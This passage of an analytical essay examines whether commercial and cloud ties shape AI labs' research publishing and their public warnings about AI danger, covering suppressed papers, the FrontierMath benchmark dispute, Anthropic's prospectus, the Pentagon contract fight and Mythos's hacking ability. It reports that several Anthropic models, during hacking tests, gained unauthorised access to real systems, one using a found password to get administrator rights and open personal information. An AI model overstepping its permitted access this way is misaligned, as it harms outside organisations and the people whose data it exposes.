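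Conference papers have become much more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers that provided code and used public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and company papers have documented their methods better than academic ones since 2018. Yet developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Companies evidently share research when they lose little by doing so, but keep details of the products they sell secret.

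### Free computing for academics

Cloud providers also give computing directly to academics, usually as credits that researchers can spend only on the donor's cloud. When the US government began a pilot of a national AI research resource in January 2024, Microsoft promised $20 million in credits, and Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software. Many academics need the help. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 scientists at 35 institutions, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower.

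Cloud credits can cost a provider much less than their face value. At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, $1 million pays for about 425,000 hours. If the chips would otherwise stand idle and cost 40 cents an hour to run, the gift costs the provider about $170,000. In a shortage, it costs nearly the full $1 million in lost sales. In return, the provider gets researchers and students who know how to use its systems. Google also expects participants in its free TPU access programme to publish their research and give feedback on the chips. It doesn't require them to be positive, and its request is much milder than Microsoft's 2016 draft contract, which would have had OpenAI "evangelize" Microsoft's products.

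Free computing could change the mix of published research even if no researcher changes topics or conclusions. Suppose 100 groups each write two papers a year, half of the groups on small models and half on large ones. If computing credits let the large-model groups write three each, large models account for 60% of the papers, up from 50%. Philosophers of science call a related process industrial selection, in which companies fund only the researchers whose methods or views already suit them.

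It is hard to say whether commercial ties have changed what AI firms publish and promote, because cloud credits often don't appear in the data. Gnewuch and Ruas identified funding from papers' acknowledgements and note that support can also take the form of computing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of journal editors who had company funding, and found that the records showed this funding in only 14% of the years when the editors had it.

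Cloud credits evidently don't always stop researchers from criticising the donor. Two of that study's four authors belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money and Azure credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies whose influence they criticised, and they disclosed this. But one critical paper is little evidence about the larger number of researchers who might prefer a topic their donor will like.

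Research by academics who receive cloud credits comes closer to isolating the effect of a cloud tie than anything a lab publishes about its own models, because most of these academics have no AI product to sell. A study could compare applicants who narrowly won credits with those who narrowly missed out, and see whether the winners went on to study larger models or reach different conclusions. The cloud providers hold the application records such a study would need.

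### Disputed papers and departures

Google in 2020 is the best-documented case of a company changing what its researchers published. In December of that year, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race. In at least three cases, Google asked them not to cast its technology in a negative light. For one paper, a manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

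That paper was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. Reuters compared an internal draft with the published version. The draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, while the published version said that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Outsiders rarely get to see both texts. The change protected Google's video and advertising business but had no clear connection to renting out computing.

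The more famous dispute that year was more directly related to computing. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, had co-written a paper on whether language models could be too big. It discussed the energy needed to train them and their tendency to repeat biases. Managers told her to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

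Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that the paper had ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that it fell short of the company's standard for publication. He also said Google was working to improve its review process. The paper appeared in March 2021 anyway and became one of the most widely discussed in the field. Google was building large models into its search engine, which is enough to explain its reaction, although its business of renting out computing might well also have given it a reason to dislike an argument against ever-larger models.

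By 2025, Google DeepMind was reportedly restricting publication because of competition. The *Financial Times* reported in April that the lab had introduced a tougher review and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee said DeepMind had blocked research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to retaliate against OpenAI.

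DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and put out hundreds of papers a year. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave other companies time to fix the flaws before it published. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in DeepMind's published research between 2023 and 2024, before the *Financial Times* report. They attribute the fall partly to competition and partly to DeepMind's change from a research lab into a product developer.

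WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work and had expanded under a new chief economist. If WIRED's sources were right, OpenAI's most likely motive was to avoid alarming the public and politicians about lost jobs. Microsoft would share that motive, but so would any company that sells AI to employers.

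David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI firms weren't careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He argued that releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

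OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but TechCrunch, which covered the resignation, reported no connection between the two. Robinson's reported criticism is more about how OpenAI works than about what it allowed him to write. It suggests that the reports were written under time pressure, not that anyone falsified them.

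None of these people accused a cloud provider of asking for a change. That is weak evidence that providers stay out of such decisions, because a researcher whose paper is blocked may not know who objected.

### Competitors, security and who stays

OpenAI's history allows a rough before-and-after test of whether a cloud investment makes a lab more secretive. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but in May 2020 OpenAI still published GPT-3's size, the make-up of its training data and the amount of computing used. In March 2023 it withheld all of this for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

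Microsoft's money was therefore not enough to make OpenAI secretive. By 2023, however, ChatGPT had become a hugely popular product with rivals chasing it. Microsoft had also announced a much larger investment in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 appeared, so the timing doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of a closer tie.

DeepMind offers a cleaner comparison. Google, a cloud provider, has owned it since 2014, yet for years DeepMind published some of the field's most useful results. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study, for example, showed how competitors could get a better model from the same amount of training computing by making it smaller and giving it more data. The smaller model was also cheaper to run. The tighter publication rules came after Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023 and made the combined lab responsible for competing with ChatGPT.

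Security is a good reason to withhold information such as instructions for breaking into computer systems, but a poor reason to withhold a study of employment or a test in which a rival's model did better. When a lab cites security for leaving out both dangerous details and the amount of computing it used, readers have reason to suspect that it left out the computing figure for competitive reasons.

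Who works at a lab also shapes what it publishes. Strauss and colleagues attribute the labs' focus on model behaviour, and their relative neglect of how people use models, partly to concern about existential risk among the labs' founders and staff. These researchers would probably choose the same topics whoever invested in the lab. Departures, however, could benefit a cloud provider even if it does nothing. If economists who want to publish bad news leave, the remaining team may publish less of it without anyone having to reject a paper.

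### Did the promoted claims come true?

If commercial interest inflated what AI companies say about capabilities, their forecasts should have been too high. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. AI experts had expected too little progress, and the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) had been the furthest off.

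Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. The forecast was too low even allowing for the dispute over how to record sales through cloud platforms. OpenAI's lower figure of $50 billion and Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue add up to about $118 billion.

The leaders erred in the direction you would expect from their interests, but only slightly. Anyone who had heavily discounted their forecasts because of those interests would have been less accurate. This doesn't prove that the leaders were unbiased. They see unreleased models, which should make them more accurate than outsiders, and they can spend money to make their predictions come true. Eighteen months of fast progress would also make anyone who always predicts fast progress look accurate. Even Todd, who was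 more bullish than most, expected a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

Individual claims have been less reliable than the overall record. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. Amodei had expected programmers to keep giving directions for a while, so the 88% figure doesn't contradict him. But even at Google, one of the world's largest software companies, AI came to write most of the code later than he had said it might write essentially all of it.

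In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test OpenAI had paid for. No other model had passed 2%. After the announcement, Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed the funding and said that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract had kept it from saying so earlier, and it later apologised for not being more open. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

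When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. Epoch's test used a somewhat different set of problems from OpenAI's December test, and OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The December result had also used much more computing per problem than customers later got. OpenAI's December claim was therefore probably true of a system that was never sold. The claim also promoted the benefits of using more computing, which suited Microsoft, but OpenAI had its own reasons to announce a record.

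Google DeepMind made two statements in autumn 2026 that are hard to reconcile with a single commercial message. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, it reported that using AI in research had not significantly sped up its own progress. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it credited the unusually high score of its latest Gemini model to more computing and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

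Both statements could be true, because if progress gets harder every year, AI's help might be what keeps it steady. The November statement may also cover newer work. The October statement is more useful to readers because it gave numbers and played down an exciting claim, but a company that rents out computing might also be expected to credit computing for the gains. The November statement makes Google look like a stronger competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. Since a commercial motive can explain either statement after the fact, neither is good evidence of such a motive.

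### Findings that could cost the publisher money

Some company research, however, has found that using more computing power can make models perform worse. In July 2025, Gema, Hägele and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, published *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They built tasks on which models did worse when reasoning for longer. Claude models, for example, became more distracted by irrelevant details in simple counting problems.

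Anthropic published a finding that longer reasoning can make AI models perform worse on some tasks, at a time when Amazon and Google both owned large stakes in the company. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, so a seller of computing would rather not see such a finding. At least in this case, the cloud tie didn't stop publication. But the finding did little harm to either investor, because the researchers had designed the tasks to expose a weakness, and longer reasoning still helped on many ordinary tests.

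Shen and Tamkin, in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), reported a result that was awkward for the company, because coding is one of the main uses that businesses pay it for. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The group with the assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, against 67% for the others, and didn't finish significantly faster.

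Cloud providers publish unwelcome findings too. Microsoft sells AI assistants to office workers, and researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 such workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Workers who had more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it.

These papers show that neither company suppresses everything that might hurt sales. They can't show how much each company suppresses, because readers have no list of the tests it ran. Publishing some bad news can also make the rest of a lab's research more believable. The papers that DeepMind's reviewers delayed or rejected, along with the reviewers' reasons, would be much better evidence than the papers they approved.

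## Do AI firms profit from warning about AI's dangers?

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell. The heads of several AI labs have instead warned that AI could kill everyone, and people disagree about why.

Warnings may help AI firms sell their products by making them sound powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Sam Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a $100 million bomb shelter, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Customers pay for capable models, and a model that is too dangerous to release sounds capable. But Altman runs Anthropic's main rival and has given similar warnings himself.

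Others think labs want rules that small rivals can't afford. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a startup with $100 million in sales. Lansing (2026) makes a milder argument in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, that warnings make the company look trustworthy and that it would like to write the rules itself.

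A simpler explanation is that people at the labs mean what they say, even when it hurts them. Sean Goedecke, who has spent years on the fringes of the online community where many of these ideas developed, argued in September 2026 that lab staff are sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha also rejects the idea that Dario Amodei is stoking fear to protect his market position. Probably the best argument for sincerity is that Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

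Finally, some people think labs warn too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On this view, a company that has to raise money and keep up with rivals will say less about the dangers than its staff believe.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Why labs warn as they do | When or where warnings should be strongest | What they should describe | What the lab should do about rules |
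|---|---|---|---|
| To advertise power | Around launches and share sales | Dangers that come from great ability | Nothing in particular |
| To get useful rules | When lawmakers are listening | Dangers from smaller or less careful developers | Support rules that hurt rivals more |
| Because they mean it | Everywhere, even where it costs money | The lab's own failures too | Support rules that slow it down |
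| Pressure mutes them | Among staff and people who have left | Distant dangers more than current faults | Weaken rules that bind it |

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. A sincere warning can still win customers, and investors may have preferred founders whose sincere beliefs made the product sound important.

### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The section makes up about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

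The length of Anthropic's risk section is, by itself, weak evidence of how worried the company is. American securities law requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. Investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk, but listing an unlikely one has almost no downside, so lawyers tend to include everything. Quantinuum is a better comparison than Meta, which went public in 2012, when filings were generally shorter. Quantinuum's risk section is almost three quarters as long as Anthropic's, though nobody considers its computers a threat to human survival.

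The content of Anthropic's IPO filing is more unusual. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mills calls it the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in an IPO filing. The company also says that its success depends on developing the most capable models, whose abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, points out that the company might recognise a sharp acceleration in its own progress only after it has happened.

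Anthropic also reports incidents that have already happened. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Companies have a legal reason to report such incidents, because American courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened.

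Another disclosure shows that misuse can bring in money. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this money came from developers who were using Claude's answers to train their own models.

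Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". He notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems with controlling its models as ordinary engineering. The main sentence on existential risk, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic reports that some people are worried but doesn't say whether it agrees.

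Anthropic's leaders are much more direct elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In a January essay for general readers, he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

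Mowshowitz therefore seems right about extinction, but less clearly so about loss of control, because Anthropic writes in its own voice that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted this kind of rewording seven weeks before the filing. If Anthropic repeated its staff's words in the filing, it would give lawyers and hostile politicians a signed document to use against it. If it left the subject out, its head of alignment research would be on record contradicting it. The wording Anthropic chose avoids both problems. Chakravorti notes that the company even lists its candour as a risk, because its statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in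 litigation".

### Why extinction may not worry investors

A warning about human extinction may do little to deter a company's investors. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and is choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond. Both would be worthless if everyone died, so the risk gives the investor no reason to prefer either one. If the same warning also convinces the investor that AI is enormously powerful, the shares become more attractive.

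Investors seem to reason roughly that if AI is so dangerous, companies and governments must spend money on AI to defend themselves. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said no when asked whether he cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that attention to the danger is "what you want" while a company is pitching to investors before a listing. But Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more worried about ordinary security failures, such as the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value.

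A purely self-interested lab would therefore talk freely about extinction and keep quiet about current faults. Anthropic doesn't fit this description well, since it disclosed the break-ins and wrote about extinction more cautiously than it does elsewhere. It fits better on harms to users' skills. Chakravorti found that the filing mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills, although earlier in the year Anthropic had published its own experiment in which programmers learned less with an AI assistant.

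More broadly, Chakravorti complains that the filing covers only harms that could cost Anthropic money. A prospectus is meant to cover those harms, but Anthropic tells investors on the first page that the law requires it to balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a second document about risks to everyone else, and his own register of such risks has 103 entries.

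### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most expensive stand on safety was over a contract. It let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the court's opinion:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
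| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth declares Claude a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

President Trump also said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately after Anthropic's refusal.

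Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the label in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) thought the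 court would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

The two courts disagree about what the Pentagon was punishing. If Lin is right, the government made an example of Anthropic for criticising it. If the Washington majority is right, the dispute arose because Anthropic restricts what customers may do. Either way, Anthropic gave up business that a lab using safety only as advertising would probably have kept, since such a lab could have accepted the Pentagon's terms and gone on warning about superintelligence.

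It is unclear how much business Anthropic gave up. In April the Washington court said the company was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026), but it weighed that against the military's needs and called it "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" (MeriTalk). Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, though nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the label. The refusal also brought Anthropic favourable attention, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic still warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the cases end.

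A broad ban could also have cost cloud providers money by stopping them from selling Claude to any company with a defence contract. Microsoft, a large supplier to the Pentagon, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In this case, Microsoft's interest in selling Claude helped Anthropic keep its safety restrictions.

### Political costs

Anthropic expects its views to keep causing problems for it, and warns in its prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". That could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also says that regulators have already used its disclosures as a reason to scrutinize it more closely, and that less open competitors may escape such scrutiny.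 It says it will still argue for rules that could slow its growth.

These warnings are partly legal boilerplate, but Trump has shown real hostility to Anthropic, calling it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". The company still has access to the White House, since Amodei had dinner with Trump in September and attended a White House meeting on AI. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, also told Axios that some investors fear talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute everyone else's shares.

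### Did the Mythos warning sell Claude?

Altman's charge that Anthropic was selling fear can be partly tested, because outsiders have examined what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in finding software weaknesses and in building exploits, which use those weaknesses to break in. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

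Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them on building exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Epoch AI explains that sceptics who called the two models equally good were looking at scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

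Some of the scores came from Anthropic, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found the model more capable than earlier ones. In one simulated attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

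The evidence on finding software weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so people were searching much harder. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already checked the same code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than them.

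Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic's Mythos model was better than earlier ones, but Amazon gains when Claude sells. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has less to gain. It rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who objected that outsiders couldn't test the model and that it "smells overhyped". That objection was fair in April, but Epoch AI's review addresses a good part of it.

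The warning was therefore mostly accurate about exploits and probably too strong about finding flaws. Even an accurate warning can be good advertising. If serving Mythos cost the company-wide average of 15 cents per dollar of sales, the $100 million of free use cost Anthropic about $15 million, though the real cost was probably higher because chips were scarce.

Anthropic's revenue jumped in the quarter when it announced Mythos Preview, but it had already taken in about as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Most customers couldn't buy Mythos Preview. Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. The sales figures can't show how much of the growth came from the publicity.

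A shortage of chips could also explain the limited release. A lab that can't serve a large new model to everyone loses less by restricting it, and it looks better if it says the model is too dangerous than if it says the model is too expensive to run. There is no direct evidence that this was Anthropic's reason, but because it is possible, even the restriction doesn't prove that the company's warning was sincere.

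Amodei's essays also both warn about AI and promote it. Quartz counted twelve uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his January essay and read the piece partly as a positioning statement. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens by arguing that governments move too slowly, since AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, a claim that could also be used to sell AI.

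### Do warnings follow each company's business?

Companies' positions on regulation are a better test than their speeches because companies spend money and political favours to influence regulation. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The table shows where six companies stood on that statement and on some major policy disputes since. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models liable for some disasters. The later SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents.

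| Company | 2023 extinction statement | Position on rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chief executive didn't sign | Reportedly lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Chief technology officer and chief scientist signed | Proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, reportedly lobbied for the ban in 2025 |
| Google | Head of Google DeepMind signed | Opposed SB 1047, reportedly lobbied for the ban |
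| Nvidia | Chief executive didn't sign | Opposed limits on chip exports |
| OpenAI | Altman signed | Asked Congress for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed | Got SB 1047 softened and then leaned towards it, backed SB 53, opposed the ban |

Companies' positions follow their business interests most closely on chip exports. Nvidia fought limits on selling its chips to China. In late 2025 Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips, reportedly backed a bill to give American customers priority over Chinese ones. Anthropic argued for strict limits on grounds of national security and safety, but the limits would also leave more chips for Anthropic and fewer for its Chinese rivals. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has said he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says about AI's dangers.

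The proposed ban on state laws is more informative, because Anthropic and its investors wanted different things. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for the ban. Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times* that month, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic publicly opposed Amazon and Google on this even though both own stakes in it and have contracts with it. This is some of the best evidence that a cloud provider's interests don't determine what a lab says about regulation, although the ban probably mattered less to Amazon and Google than their contracts with Anthropic did.

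Anthropic's record only partly fits the theory about shutting out rivals. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which include Anthropic but not most startups. SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047, and Anthropic had already published most of what SB 53 requires. Lansing writes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for major changes to that bill in July 2024, including removing penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, but a month later it told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

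Lansing also reports that Anthropic has quietly promoted its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing finds the number revealing, but SB 53 uses the same number in its definition of a catastrophe, so Anthropic may have borrowed it. The power to block models would mostly affect the few companies with the most capable ones. Officials would rarely use it against a startup, but they would rarely use it against Anthropic either if they had to show that deaths were imminent.

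OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest sign that commercial position alone doesn't determine what AI firms say about AI's dangers. They depend on cloud providers in similar ways, yet they took different sides on SB 1047. OpenAI has also changed its position more. Altman told senators in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but in May 2025 he said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By then his business was much larger and the White House was hostile to regulation, so the change is consistent with the idea that pressure leads firms to soften their warnings. Customers may explain some of the difference between the labs, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a reputation for caution.

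Other people who have warned about AI don't fit the profit explanation either. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement although his employer sells advertising, computing and AI to customers it doesn't want to frighten. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 while running xAI, which the bill would have covered. He may have been sincere, since he had warned about AI for a decade, but xAI was also behind its rivals and could have gained from anything that slowed them.

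Lobbying budgets add little evidence because the disclosure forms list subjects but not which side a company took. In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft each spent around $10 million or more across all their interests. Election spending is easier to interpret. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a group opposed to strict AI rules that raised about $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

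In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent treated AI mainly as a source of competition, lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. None warned of extinction, although Anthropic did in its own filing. The same securities law applied to all five companies, so the law can't fully explain Anthropic's warning. Anthropic's earlier warnings may be part of the reason, since it would have been hard to defend leaving out a danger that its chief executive gives a 10% to 25% chance.

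OpenAI has not filed a prospectus, but for years it told investors in its for-profit company that they might never see a return and that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. This warning was honest, but it also helped sell the investment by suggesting that OpenAI's technology could transform the economy.

### People who leave and people who stay

If commercial pressure discourages AI firms' employees from giving warnings, we would expect them to say more after they leave. But Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, criticised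 its culture when he left in October 2026.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, which suggests that warnings help a lab recruit. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and told *The Wall Street Journal* that events could be out of control by the end of 2027 in the most aggressive scenarios. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had left in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril".

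Coxon's warning reached people who don't normally follow AI. A reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote that a friend who covers the arts had asked her group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The reporter also complained that Coxon had offered too few specifics and too little evidence.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt, because Anthropic was about to go public. State of AI thought this unlikely. Companies preparing a listing normally try to control what their staff say, and the banks selling the shares wouldn't want to read that their client has no plan for superintelligence. Singh's view that such attention helps a listing weakens this argument, but doesn't show that anyone planned the publicity. Coxon also accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, which its marketing staff would be unlikely to arrange.

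Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the next day and agreed about the danger. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about future systems that could improve themselves. According to Lansing, Amodei also publicly backed Coxon's concerns. Lansing points out that Anthropic could hardly deny them when a draft prospectus already confirmed them.

Staff at other companies have contradicted their employers too. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said in June 2025 that banning state AI laws would hold progress back, while Microsoft was reportedly lobbying for the ban. These are senior people who would be hard to replace, so a junior researcher might feel less free to do the same.

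Hubinger and Coxon said similar things about how dangerous AI could become, but only Coxon condemned Anthropic's conduct. Pressure at Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to stop staff from saying that AI might kill everyone. It would be more likely to stop them from calling for changes at Anthropic that could cost the company and its cloud providers money, such as canceling a launch or using fewer chips.

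## Do computing contracts make it harder for a lab to slow down?

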